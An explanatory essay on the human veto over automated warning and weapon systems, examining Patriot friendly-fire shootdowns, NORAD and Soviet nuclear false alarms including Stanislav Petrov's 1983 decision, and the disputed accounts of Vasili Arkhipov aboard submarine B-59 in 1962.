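# Nuclear false alarms and air-defence friendly fire as tests of the human veto over automated systems

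## What is a human veto over a warning or weapon system?

A human veto is a person's power to stop an action that a machine, or a chain of command, has proposed or begun. Armed forces keep people at the controls of missile-warning computers and air-defence weapons partly so that someone can refuse when the equipment is wrong. In September 1983 a satellite warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the Soviet officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report false. In March 2003 the crew of a US Army Patriot battery, a ground unit with a radar and interceptor missiles, had about one minute to judge an object that their screen marked as a missile coming straight at them. They fired, but the object was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, and both of its crew died.

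Petrov and the Patriot crew each received a false report and had a chance to reject it. The value of that chance depends a good deal on the person's place in the process.

### From sensor to shot

The U.S. Army's December 2020 field manual on air and missile defence divides the process into steps that the other American services also follow under slightly different names. A radar detects an object. The system follows the object's successive positions and displays it as a track, which is a moving symbol with a number, a position and a classification. Classification determines what kind of object it is, such as a fighter or a cruise missile, and identification determines whose it is. The next steps are to estimate what the object threatens and when it will arrive, and to choose a launcher and missile to meet it. Then the engagement starts, and afterwards the crew checks whether the target is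 gone.

Patriot's computer provisionally identifies an object before anyone looks at the screen. Its software labels hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the summary of the British inquiry into the Tornado's loss.

An operator can still refuse at several points. They can doubt the system's label and try to check it, decide not to fire, or, on Patriot, abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley (2017) explains the in-flight abort in *Patriot Wars*, drawing on more than 35 years' work on air-defence systems as an Army engineering psychologist.

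People above the battery also hold a veto. Under the Army manual, a regional or sector air-defence commander, who has a fuller picture of the airspace, normally keeps the authority to fire at aircraft. Commanders commonly delegate authority to fire at ballistic missiles to the battalion or lower, because the decision has to be quick. According to the manual, delegation may raise the risk of fratricide, or shooting at one's own side.

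The label on a track also helps determine who decides whether to fire. A distant commander with a wide view handles an unknown aircraft, but an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's emissions, requires an urgent decision from the crew it threatens. Once the Patriot software had misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, the crew could fire in self-defence without the commander, one of the people who might have caught the error.

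More people handle a warning of nuclear attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, describes the American system of around 1980. Satellites scanned for the heat of rocket plumes, and radars for missiles in flight. Computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian headquarters, turned the data into displays and messages for the bomber and missile command and for the Pentagon. Officers there judged whether the attack was real before anyone asked the president to order retaliation. Any of them could question the warning, but precautions began before they had reached a judgement. During a false alarm in November 1979, for example, NORAD launched ten fighters.

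The human part of such a chain can be much shorter. In the 1980s the Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter in case an American first strike killed its leaders. Under set conditions, such as nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, a few people in a bunker could set off the launch orders, and only they could have vetoed the launch.

### What happens if nobody acts

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it.

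If an operator is unsure for the whole minute, no missile launches in semi-automatic mode, but one does in automatic mode. Hesitation, distraction and a dead telephone line all work as a refusal in semi-automatic mode and as consent in automatic mode. The setting therefore also determines whether an inattentive crew's mistake will be to let an attacker through or to let the machine shoot at whatever it has classified as hostile.

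The Army manual is slightly unclear on this point. It uses "manual" for the mode in which an operator must start the engagement. In automatic mode, the system starts the engagement by itself when something on the list of defended places is under threat, and the operator can prevent the shot or destroy the missile afterwards. The same paragraph says that an operator "must validate" engagements even in automatic mode, which sounds like a requirement for approval, but if the system does not wait for the validation, it still fires by default. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, also read automatic mode as one that needs no human action but that a human can halt. They find nearly the same pair of settings on Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard air-defence system. One setting picks out threatening targets and leaves the engagement to the crew, while another, called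 Auto-Special, fires at anything that meets preset criteria unless someone intervenes.

Automatic mode exists because crews cannot engage some targets manually. Hawley, who has reservations about the mode, accepts that intercepting a ballistic missile is too complex and too quick for a person to manage each step, and that a mass attack could overwhelm a crew working by hand. The 2020 manual therefore requires manual engagement for aircraft, drones and cruise missiles, and permits either mode for ballistic and anti-radiation missiles. Hawley objects that Patriot's automatic mode is close to all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence the engagement other than by stopping it.

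Operators also do different work in the two modes. In semi-automatic mode the operator is "in the loop", which means the computer helps but people continually make the important decisions. In automatic mode the operator is "on the loop" and exercises supervisory control, watching an automated process and stepping in when it goes wrong. The difference is roughly like driving a car versus sitting behind the wheel while it drives itself. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded at the Army's air-defence centre after the 2003 shootdowns, described the supervisor's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." A supervisor has to stay alert through long uneventful stretches and follow the situation closely enough to know when to intervene.

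Setting a system to semi-automatic doesn't guarantee that a person is making the decisions. An operator who approves every recommendation without checking it adds little but delay. Hawley concludes that an automated system operated by a badly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated.

### False alarms, misses and the rules for firing

A false alarm is a warning of an attack, or the classification of an object as hostile, when there is no attack. In October 1960 an early-warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the Moon and generated a report of a missile attack, which the people receiving it soon recognised as false. A miss is a failure to recognise or respond to a real attack. When an Iraqi jet attacked the frigate USS Stark in May 1987, the crew did not fire at the missiles that hit the ship.

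A veto protects only against false alarms. Refusing to fire during a real attack is a miss, so an officer who always refused would avoid killing friendly pilots but never stop a missile. How often each danger arises depends on how many missiles and friendly aircraft are in the sky. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a Pentagon advisory board's figures of nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have had to counter and 41,000 aircraft flights in the first 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war. With so many friendly aircraft flying, even a rare misclassification had many chances to happen.

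Identification friend or foe, or IFF, is meant to identify friendly aircraft. A ground station or ship sends a radio query, and a friendly aircraft's transponder should reply with the right code. A correct reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, since a transponder can fail and the unit asking may lack the right codes. The Tornado gave no reply, and the British inquiry concluded that its IFF had a fault its crew didn't know about. A 1991 Navy training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote warns sailors that the equipment may be malfunctioning, then tells them to assume the aircraft is hostile if time is short and no correct reply comes.

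Rules of engagement set when a crew may fire. They can create or remove a veto without any change to the equipment. In March 2003 the rules let a Patriot crew shoot in self-defence at an anti-radiation missile. After Patriot had also shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet, the Air Force withdrew that permission, and a battery could then fire only when an Air Force controller specifically authorised it. As Hawley points out, a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for that to be practical.

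Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. Kahn and colleagues divide it into errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong instruction, and errors of omission, in which people do nothing because no alert came. They class the Patriot shootdowns as errors of commission. Their example of omission is a driver who relies on automated steering and fails to react to a hazard the system has not detected. The bias matters to a veto because a person with the authority, the button and the time to overrule a system may still have no inclination to do so.

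### Four questions to ask of each case

Was the machine wrong? Did the person have the authority and a working means to refuse? How much time did the person have? What independent evidence did they have, meaning information about the threat that did not come from the system itself?

An automated warning or weapon system usually consists of several machines, which can fail separately. In November 1979 the American satellites and radars were working properly, but software that simulated a Soviet attack had been feeding NORAD's live display. In June 1980 a faulty chip put the digit 2 where zeros belonged in NORAD's outgoing messages. In the Tornado case, Patriot's radar was tracking a real object, but the classification was wrong. When the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, according to Kahn and colleagues' summary, its Aegis system worked correctly and the crew misreported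 what it showed.

In some incidents, the judgement to be overruled may have come from a person rather than an automated system. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down one American Super Hornet and narrowly missed another, as Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts. The ship had identified the lost jet as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Whether this case tests a human veto depends on how much of that identification came from software and how much from sailors. When three American F-15Es were shot down over Kuwait in March 2026, early reports blamed Kuwaiti air defences. Later reporting, summarised in AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, points to a Kuwaiti fighter, in which case there may have been no automated battery to overrule. Aboard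 a Soviet submarine in 1962, Vasili Arkhipov reportedly opposed a proposal to use a nuclear torpedo, but that proposal came from another officer, not an automated system.

Authority and means can come apart. Petrov had no power to launch anything or to forbid a launch; what he controlled was the report he passed up the chain. A working means also includes knowing which action stops the shot. Before the Hornet's loss, Patriot crews were holding their launchers on standby as a precaution. The officer in charge ordered them to ready, intending only to prepare, and by Hawley's account the system, still in automatic mode, fired. (Brookings, relying on a 2019 study, has an operator approving the shot.)

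The crew that shot down the Tornado had one minute to decide. American radars of the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes' warning of a Soviet missile attack, and later satellites gave 25 to 30, but a missile launched from a submarine near the coast might leave only three to seven. The person who decides gets only part of the warning time. According to Robert Gates, a former White House official and later defence secretary, the president would have had three to seven minutes to decide in 1979.

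Those minutes are most useful to someone who has another source to consult. In 1979 the false attack appeared simultaneously on screens at NORAD, the bomber command and the Pentagon, but their agreement confirmed nothing because all three used the same faulty data. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* describes how it helped to call the radar sites, which were detecting no missiles. The Patriot crew had far less information to check against. Their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, and they reached headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery.

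| Date | System | What the machine reported | What people did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1960 | Early-warning radar, Greenland | Missile attack (echoes from the Moon) | Recognised the report as false | No attack, no retaliation |
| October 1962 | Soviet submarine B-59 | No machine warning at issue | Arkhipov reportedly opposed using a nuclear torpedo | No torpedo fired |
| November 1979 | NORAD computers | Mass Soviet missile attack | Launched fighters and a command aircraft; checked other sensors | Alarm called off |
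| June 1980 | NORAD computers | 2, then 200, submarine-launched missiles | Started bomber engines; checked other sensors | Alarm called off |
| September 1983 | Soviet warning satellites | Five American missiles | Petrov reported a false alarm | No attack, no retaliation |
| July 1988 | Aegis, USS Vincennes | A climbing aircraft | Reported a descending military aircraft and fired | Iran Air Flight 655 destroyed, 290 dead |
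| March 2003 | Patriot, Kuwait | Anti-radiation missile | Fired in self-defence | RAF Tornado destroyed, two dead |
| April 2003 | Patriot, Iraq | Ballistic missile (a false track) | Brought launchers to ready; accounts differ on who or what fired | US Navy Hornet destroyed, pilot dead |
| December 2024 | USS Gettysburg, Red Sea | Jet identified aboard as a cruise missile; the software's part needs separating from the crew's | Fired on two friendly jets | One Super Hornet destroyed, one narrowly missed |

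## What did Stanislav Petrov refuse to do in 1983?

Serpukhov-15, a closed military site about 70 km south-west of Moscow, controlled the Soviet Union's missile-warning satellites. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer there reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. The officer in charge that night, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. His own interviews contradict the popular story that he kept the warning to himself, and specialists on Soviet nuclear forces doubt its claim that he prevented a nuclear war.

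Nearly all the detail comes from Petrov, who gave his best-known interviews between 1999 and 2015 and did not always tell the story the same way. The Soviet military kept the incident secret until the early 1990s, when Colonel General Yuri Votintsev, who had commanded its missile-defence forces, disclosed it. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, finds almost no documents on Soviet accidents of any kind, so historians rely on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

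### How sunlight became five missiles

The satellite system was called Oko, Russian for "eye". Each satellite carried a telescope with a mirror about 50 cm across and an infrared sensor to detect the heat of a missile's engine soon after launch. Podvig (2002) explains in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* that the satellites looked sideways, past the edge of the Earth, rather than straight down at the missile fields. A rising missile would then stand out against black space, so the sensor could be less sophisticated than those on American satellites. To get that view, the satellites flew long oval orbits reaching almost 40,000 km from Earth. Each could watch the American missile fields for about six hours a day, so continuous coverage required at least four. Seven were working in September 1983.

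Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) reconstruct what went wrong in *False alarm, nuclear danger*. The satellite Cosmos 1382 was near the top of its orbit, watching Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American missile field. Its sidelong view normally kept sunlight out of the sensor, because the light had to cross a lot of air and because clouds scatter it in all directions. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun, the missile field and the satellite could line up. Clouds high enough to have little air above them then reflected sunlight straight into the sensor, where it looked like rocket exhaust. The computer counted another launch each time a new cloud caught the sun.

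Forden and colleagues call the high-cloud explanation a guess. It is compatible with the official inquiry, which reportedly found that Oko's software had mishandled the signal in difficult lighting. So the satellite had detected real light, but the software had misclassified it. Programmers later rewrote the filter. In 1984 the Soviet Union also put a warning satellite over the Atlantic, which viewed the same missile fields from a second angle that the reflection could not reach.

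### The first few minutes

A siren sounded and a red panel lit up with the word "launch". Petrov sat on a mezzanine above a control room the size of a gymnasium. According to the Sun Journal, 80 technicians and 40 officers jumped up and looked towards him, and he shouted into an intercom for them to get back to work. The Washington Post's *I Had A Funny Feeling In My Gut* (1999), based on David Hoffman's interview with him, reports that the crew was in shock for 15 seconds. The system then reported four more launches, and the display changed from "launch" to "missile strike", as he recalled in BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*.

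The computer rated the reliability of its warning as "highest". Petrov told the BBC that a detection had to pass 28 or 29 checks before the system confirmed a target, and that this one had passed them all. His crew tested the equipment and software and found no fault. Operators also looked for the launch in the satellite images but did not see one.

Less than five minutes after the first alarm, with a phone in one hand and an intercom in the other, Petrov decided that the reports were false. He was not sure, and in several interviews he put the odds at 50-50. He told the BBC that he knew he had been right only when 23 minutes had passed without an explosion.

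### Did he withhold the warning?

Petrov refused to confirm a missile attack, but he did report the alarm to his superiors as a malfunction. In the BBC article, he describes ringing the duty officer at army headquarters to report it. He told the Associated Press in 2015 that he had informed his commander that the system was giving false information, as reported in The Times of Israel's *32 years ago, this man saved the world*. TIME's *Stanislav Petrov, Russian Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017) and Podvig agree that he reported it. However, NTI's *Russian systems show several missiles inbound from the United States*, a short entry from a nuclear-security organisation, states that he decided "not to report this to his superiors", and the BBC article opens with the same claim.

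The difference matters because the alarm had probably already reached Petrov's superiors. He told Hoffman that a report of a single launch did not usually go straight to the General Staff, the central command of the armed forces, but the reports of a salvo came so fast that an alert went there automatically before he could judge it. Forden and colleagues were more cautious, calling this possible because Petrov seemed to remember the General Staff phoning him for information. Podvig now thinks the alarm passed automatically through the whole chain of command. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces*, which he edited in 2001, describes a rule that would have had this effect: once the signs of an attack exceeded a certain number, the signal might go to the top without anyone's confirmation.

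In the BBC interview, Petrov speaks as if his commanders would learn of the attack only when he picked up the phone. That version is less well supported, since his earliest detailed interview and later specialist work both suggest the alarm would have reached them anyway. If so, his silence would have left them with a missile warning but no opinion from the people who ran the satellites.

The BBC also says Petrov breached his instructions. According to him, the protocol required the duty officer to decide from the computer's readouts, with other observers serving as a support service. But Forden and colleagues say his centre's job was to validate the satellites' warnings. He seems to have had the authority to call an alarm false, and to have broken only the rule about which evidence to base that decision on.

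### How good were his reasons?

Petrov's superiors had told him many times that an American attack would be massive, a single blow meant to overwhelm Soviet defences. He reasoned that no country would start a war with only five missiles, because they could do little damage. He also thought an attack out of the blue was unlikely, even in a tense year. Neither belief came from Oko, so both count as independent evidence, but only about what the Americans would plausibly do. Petrov had no separate observation of what they were doing that night. The argument from numbers was also weaker in the first few minutes, when the count was still climbing, because a massive attack might first have shown up as one missile and then two.

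Petrov's distrust of Oko was a different kind of reason, because a system's bad record makes any alarm less convincing without showing whether missiles are on their way. The military had formally accepted Oko for service only in December 1982, and Petrov, who had worked on it since the 1970s, thought it "raw". He had grounds for this view, since only seven of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, worked for more than 100 days.

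The perfect reliability rating also made Petrov suspicious, because he doubted that a genuine detection could have passed every check under that night's conditions. A case study by Chatham House, the London policy institute, cites a later judgement that the system could not technically have reached its top rating then. Petrov's inference depended on knowing how the computer arrived at the rating, but the only data he used came from Oko itself.

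Ground radar was the only fully separate source. It showed no missiles, but this was very weak evidence against an attack because Petrov made his decision before radar could have detected any. The radars worked on a different physical principle from the satellites and reported to a different command centre, and Petrov considered them more reliable. However, they could not detect missiles below the horizon. By Forden and colleagues' figures, the radars could give up to 15 minutes' warning and the satellites perhaps 30, so real missiles would have been in flight for about 15 minutes before any radar picked them up. Petrov decided in under five minutes. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2019) allows him ten, which is still too early for radar detection.

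The satellite pictures may have been more useful. Besides the main sensor, the satellites probably carried smaller telescopes that gave operators a wide view in visible and infrared light. These images did not pass through the algorithm that had made the mistake, so a person viewing them could catch an error that the computer could not. How much they showed is uncertain. Podvig writes that the visual check failed to confirm a launch, while Chatham House says poor weather made the check impossible, in which case seeing no missile meant little. Chatham House also says that Petrov consulted readings from other Oko satellites and found that they matched the first. This is hard to reconcile with a reflection that depended on one satellite's position.

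None of this was proof, and Petrov never claimed it was. In 2015 he gave two different explanations for firmly reporting a false alarm when he thought the odds were even. He told TIME that he had not wanted to be responsible for starting a third world war. If so, he might have called the alarm false even if he had thought a real attack somewhat more likely than not, because wrongly reporting an attack seemed so much worse than missing one. But he told the Associated Press that he had had no time to think about starting a war and had only to decide how reliable the computer's information was.

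### The engineer on duty

Petrov believed that another officer would have confirmed the attack. He told the BBC that he was the only one on his team with a civilian education, and that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders. According to Russia Matters, he spent most of his time as deputy head of the department of combat algorithms refining Oko's software, and took regular 12-hour shifts at the centre to stay familiar with the system. Chatham House adds that he had been debugging the main computer for several weeks and was on duty that night only because a colleague was ill. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command who had met Petrov, thought that his training had not conditioned him to accept a computer's assessment as final.

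Petrov's background plausibly helped. He could treat the alarm as the output of a program with known weaknesses, and he understood the limits of what the reliability rating measured. But a career officer might not have confirmed the attack either. Podvig finds that Soviet operators widely regarded their warning equipment as unreliable and interpreted odd signals accordingly. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about thirty command centres of the missile forces an order to go on combat alert, and all but one recognised the mistake and did not comply.

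The military gave Petrov little thanks. Votintsev praised him at first, but a high-level commission then pressed him on why he had not written everything down during the alarm. He answered that he had a phone in one hand and the intercom in the other. He thought the commission wanted a scapegoat. He told Hoffman that he was neither punished nor rewarded, but told the BBC that he received an official reprimand for mistakes in the logbook. He said in 2004 that to decorate him, the authorities would have had to blame the people who built the system, including eminent academicians. Another duty officer who heard about the investigation would have had little reason to think that a correct refusal would help his career. International awards came only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Petrov died in May 2017 in Fryazino, near Moscow.

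### Would confirming the attack have meant war?

Three command centres stood between Petrov and the Soviet leadership. His assessment went to the command post of the early-warning army. That post passed information with its own assessment to the Air Defence Forces, which warned the General Staff. The duty officer there would only then have set up a conference call, probably with the party leader, Yuri Andropov, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Podvig finds no evidence that the higher centres were ready to accept the alarm as real, and thinks they would probably have recognised it as false without Petrov's help.

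Even if Soviet leaders had believed the warning, they could not have launched at once. In peacetime the Soviet command system physically could not carry out a launch order until the leadership issued a "preliminary command", which connected the channels the order would travel through. According to Podvig, the General Staff would then have waited for confirmation of an attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

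Soviet planners considered launching on warning in the late 1960s but rejected it because their radars could not give enough warning and they expected enough missiles to survive an American strike to retaliate afterwards. In the early 1980s they began preparing to fire while an attack was still under way, but only after the first explosions. Podvig says, "Nobody would've pressed the button" (quoted in Korducki, 2025, *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*).

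Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired major general and an expert on Russia's nuclear forces, also played down Petrov's decision, but for a different reason. He told the Associated Press that the leadership would have waited for the radars. According to the 2001 chapter, radar confirmation was also a condition of the "missile attack" signal, without which nobody could give a launch order, although the leadership could have that signal generated manually. Dvorkin and Podvig disagree about when a Soviet launch became possible, but on either view this alarm would not have been confirmed, because sunlit clouds produce no radar tracks or explosions.

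The argument that the danger was greater begins with the scarcity of evidence, since the 2001 chapter concedes that almost no information about the Russian command system is available. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* contradicts Podvig, describing the Soviet system as built on launch on warning. Some of the conflict comes from translation, since English-language writers often use "launch on warning" for a Russian term that means firing after the first warheads have landed. But Podvig accepts that the system technically allowed the leadership to launch on warning alone. If so, he is largely describing a settled practice, and frightened leaders might have departed from it.

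There is good evidence that Soviet leaders were frightened. Fischer's *A Cold War Conundrum* describes how Soviet intelligence had been on alert since 1981 for signs of a surprise American nuclear attack. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard. The United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe, and NATO was preparing Able Archer, a November exercise that rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons. That month the Soviet defence minister publicly acknowledged that his country could not tell a NATO exercise from an attack, according to a summary of documents held by the National Security Archive. In a 2000 television interview quoted by Bright Star Sound, Blair called the September alarm the closest the world had come to accidental nuclear war.

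Petrov's best argument was that a surprise attack seemed implausible. It would have seemed less so to a leader whose spies were looking for one, and who might have taken a confirmation from the satellite centre as the sign they had been waiting for. The most likely result would have been a preliminary command, for which Podvig thinks the threshold was not especially high. That command would also have authorised a reserve command post to launch under conditions like those set for Perimeter. If Soviet forces had also gone on high alert, the Americans might have thought they were preparing to attack, a risk that the 2001 chapter raises about any such alert.

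Even so, war would have required a further mistake, either by Soviet leaders willing to fire without the usual confirmation or by Americans reacting to what they saw. There is no known account of the General Staff considering action on the alarm, or of Russian leaders issuing a preliminary command in January 1995, when a Norwegian research rocket set off another warning. The sceptical reading is therefore better supported. Petrov's report probably shortened a false alarm that others would have caught, and it may have spared Soviet leaders from deciding whether to ready their missiles.

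## Did Vasili Arkhipov stop a nuclear torpedo in 1962?

Vasili Arkhipov, the Soviet naval officer whom popular histories often pair with Petrov, had to deal with an angry colleague, whereas Petrov had to judge a computer's report. On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American warships were hunting the Soviet submarine B-59. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, reportedly ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo. In the popular version, firing it required the consent of three officers, and only Arkhipov refused. National Geographic's *You and Almost Everyone You Know Owe Your Life to This Man* (2016) quotes Thomas Blanton, who directed the National Security Archive, as saying that a "guy called Vasili Arkhipov saved the world".

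Savitsky probably did give the order, and Arkhipov probably helped calm him. But there is little evidence for the three-officer rule, and the witnesses disagree about whether the worst moment came underwater or after B-59 had surfaced.

### The hunt for B-59

B-59 was one of four diesel submarines that left the Soviet Arctic on 1 October for a planned base at Mariel, Cuba. Unknown to the Americans, each carried one nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. According to *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002), a collection of naval records with commentary, the United States would have responded with nuclear weapons if a submarine had fired one.

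After President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba on 22 October, the US Navy set out to make Soviet submarines surface and identify themselves. It would drop four or five practice depth charges, explosives about the size of a hand grenade, to signal a submarine to surface heading east. Washington sent this procedure to Moscow, and Drent writes in *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea* (2003) that Moscow relayed it to B-59. But the National Security Archive (2012) reports that the submarine commanders told interviewers they never received it. If Drent is right, Savitsky had good reason to think the explosions were signals.

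American aircraft detected B-59 early on 27 October and, with helicopters and three destroyers, pursued it for about 18 hours. A diesel submarine runs on batteries underwater and needs air for the engines that recharge them, so it cannot stay down indefinitely. B-59's batteries were almost flat. Salt had blocked the diesel coolers, seals had torn and the compressors had failed. Arkhipov (1997), in *Vice-Admiral Vasili Arkhipov Presentation at the Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, put the temperature inside at 50°C, and at up to 65°C in the hottest compartments. Carbon dioxide was several times the normal level, and men fainted on duty.

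To receive messages from Moscow, a submarine had to raise an antenna above the surface at a fixed time of day, which was difficult with aircraft overhead. Dubivko, the captain of B-36, another of the four submarines, recalls in *In The Depths of the Sargasso Sea* that he needed 48 attempts to get a report through. The crews got much of their news from American public radio. According to Arkhipov, they understood that the situation was tense but learned only after returning home that it had been on the verge of war.

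Savranskaya (2005) concludes in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines* that bad communications and failing equipment might more than once have led commanders to consider using nuclear weapons.

### An order underwater

Vadim Orlov, a 25-year-old lieutenant, led B-59's radio-interception group. In *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*, he compares being under the explosions to sitting in a metal barrel while someone hits it with a sledgehammer. After about four hours a stronger blast came, and the crew thought it was the end. Drent suggests that this charge exploded closer because destroyers were now directly overhead. John Peterson, who had served on one of the destroyers, gave another possible reason at a 2002 conference in Havana. He said his crew had packed grenades into toilet-roll tubes, which held the pins in until the grenades had sunk close to the submarine.

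Savitsky, exhausted and unable to reach the General Staff, ordered the officer responsible for the nuclear torpedo to make it ready. He shouted that war might already have started and that they would sink the American ships even if they died doing it. Then, according to Orlov, he controlled his anger. He consulted Arkhipov and the deputy political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

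In his written account, Orlov does not report what either man advised. Later versions give Arkhipov different arguments, both of which would have made sense. In the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*, a news report from the Havana conference, he points out that the Americans had not ruptured the hull, which was the condition for firing. In National Geographic's version, he argues that the Americans were only asking the submarine to surface.

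### A second scare on the surface

Arkhipov made his only known public statement about the incident at a Moscow conference in October 1997. He was responding to a 1995 newspaper article by Alexander Mozgovoi, a journalist who had interviewed Orlov, and called the article part of a plan to destroy the Soviet armed forces.

In Arkhipov's account, the danger came after B-59 surfaced that night. American planes flew 20 to 30 metres above the bridge, shone searchlights and fired more than 300 shells. Savitsky could have reacted to the first burst by ordering an emergency dive, and once the submarine was underwater, nobody would have asked whether the plane had fired at it or beside it. "That is war," Arkhipov said. But a searchlight had dazzled Savitsky so badly that he could not give orders, and when he could see again, it was clear that the plane was firing wide.

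Arkhipov did not mention an order to ready the nuclear torpedo, or anything he had done himself. The National Security Archive (2022), which published the talk in English, reads it as implicitly confirming that Savitsky could have used the weapon. Arkhipov did confirm that B-59 might have opened fire, but he came closer to denying than confirming that Savitsky gave an order, since he described the captain as in no state to give one.

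Two other officers from B-59, torpedo unit commander Anatoly Leonenko and navigation group leader Viktor Mikhailov, later described the incident. The historian Serhii Plokhy used their memories in *Nuclear Folly*. According to a summary in Peace News, both agree with Orlov that Savitsky ordered the torpedo readied underwater and then changed his mind.

Leonenko also describes a second order, given after B-59 had surfaced. An American patrol plane flew over, firing tracer bullets. Savitsky thought he was under attack, hurried down from the bridge and ordered the nuclear torpedo prepared for firing at the destroyer USS Cony. The signals officer tried to follow but got stuck in the conning tower with his searchlight. Arkhipov, still on the bridge, saw the Cony flashing an apology for the plane's behaviour and shouted down to stop the preparations.

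Ryurik Ketov, who commanded B-4, told Savranskaya a similar story in 2012. In his version, the signals officer was blocking Savitsky's own way down. Arkhipov called the captain back, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. B-59 came much closer to a launch in Leonenko's version, in which the crew had begun preparing the weapon and afterwards closed the torpedo tube doors. In Ketov's, Savitsky had only shouted an order on a stairway.

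| Witness | Where he was | When his account became known | Order to ready the torpedo | Why it went no further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orlov | B-59, radio interception | 1995 and 2002 | Underwater | Savitsky calmed down and consulted two officers |
| Arkhipov | B-59, on the bridge | 1997 | None mentioned | Savitsky was dazzled, then saw the plane was firing wide |
| Leonenko and Mikhailov | B-59, torpedoes and navigation | After 2002 | Underwater; Leonenko adds another on the surface | Savitsky changed his mind; on the surface, Arkhipov saw the apology |
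| Ketov | B-4, another submarine | 2012 | On the surface | A blocked stairway, then Arkhipov |

### How reliable are the witnesses?

Savitsky had died by the time of the 1997 conference, and Arkhipov died in 1998. They could have described their exchange on the bridge better than anyone else. None of the other four witnesses saw it. Ketov was not on the submarine, and Leonenko could at most have heard what Arkhipov shouted down from the bridge.

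The Soviet paperwork from 1962 doesn't settle the question. A report the commanders drafted that December, probably written by Arkhipov, mentions no incident on B-59. The Archive infers that they meant to keep it secret, but the report would look the same if nothing had happened. The commanders did have a motive for hiding an incident. Dubivko recalls a commission that looked only for violations of orders, and he heard that Marshal Grechko, who received their reports at the defence ministry, would rather they had sunk than surfaced.

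American logs confirm that the destroyers dropped practice charges and that B-59 surfaced that evening, but they cannot show what Savitsky said inside. They also cast doubt on the reported gunfire. Drent dismisses a story that Tracker aircraft strafed the submarine's wake, because Trackers carried no machine guns. The plane in Leonenko's story, however, was a Neptune. Gary Slaughter, a signaller on the Cony, remembered it dropping incendiary devices, with blinding flashes, to light up the scene for its cameras. Men who had just come up into the dark could have mistaken the flashes for gunfire. Slaughter also recalled sending the apology, so an American witness supports that part of the story.

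The submariners' stories may have been embellished over the decades. Drent warns that they contain far-fetched elements, and thinks the story that a destroyer passed bread and cigarettes to B-59 is almost certainly false. Komarov (2022), in *Подводники в Карибском кризисе* ("Submariners in the Caribbean Crisis"), a Russian history of the deployment, likewise finds the participants' published recollections one-sided and unsupported by documents.

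Burr and Blanton report that in 2002 the other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given such an order. Ketov was one of those commanders, so his later account looks like a change of mind, although he may only have been repeating what he had heard since.

The underwater order has the best support, because three men who were aboard describe it. Their accounts may not be fully independent, since Leonenko's and Mikhailov's drew attention only after Orlov's had become famous. Peace News suggests there were two scares that night, one underwater and one on the surface. That would reconcile most of the testimony, but only if Orlov left out the second scare and Ketov the first.

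Even if Savitsky did order the torpedo readied, he might not have fired it. Nikolai Shumkov, captain of B-130, also ordered his torpedoes prepared, including the nuclear one, while American destroyers were dropping charges. He was trying to impress his political officer, and told subordinates that he did not intend to use the nuclear torpedo because the explosion would destroy their own submarine. That danger might not have deterred Savitsky, who by Orlov's account had just said he was willing to die.

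### Did three officers have to agree?

Sources give two versions of the supposed rule. In the version National Geographic describes as the usual one, a captain needed the consent of all three senior officers aboard. In The National Interest's *Did You Know?* (2020), the captain and the political officer would normally have been enough, but Arkhipov happened to be aboard and his consent was needed too. Orlov writes only that Savitsky consulted the other two officers, and does not mention a vote or a rule.

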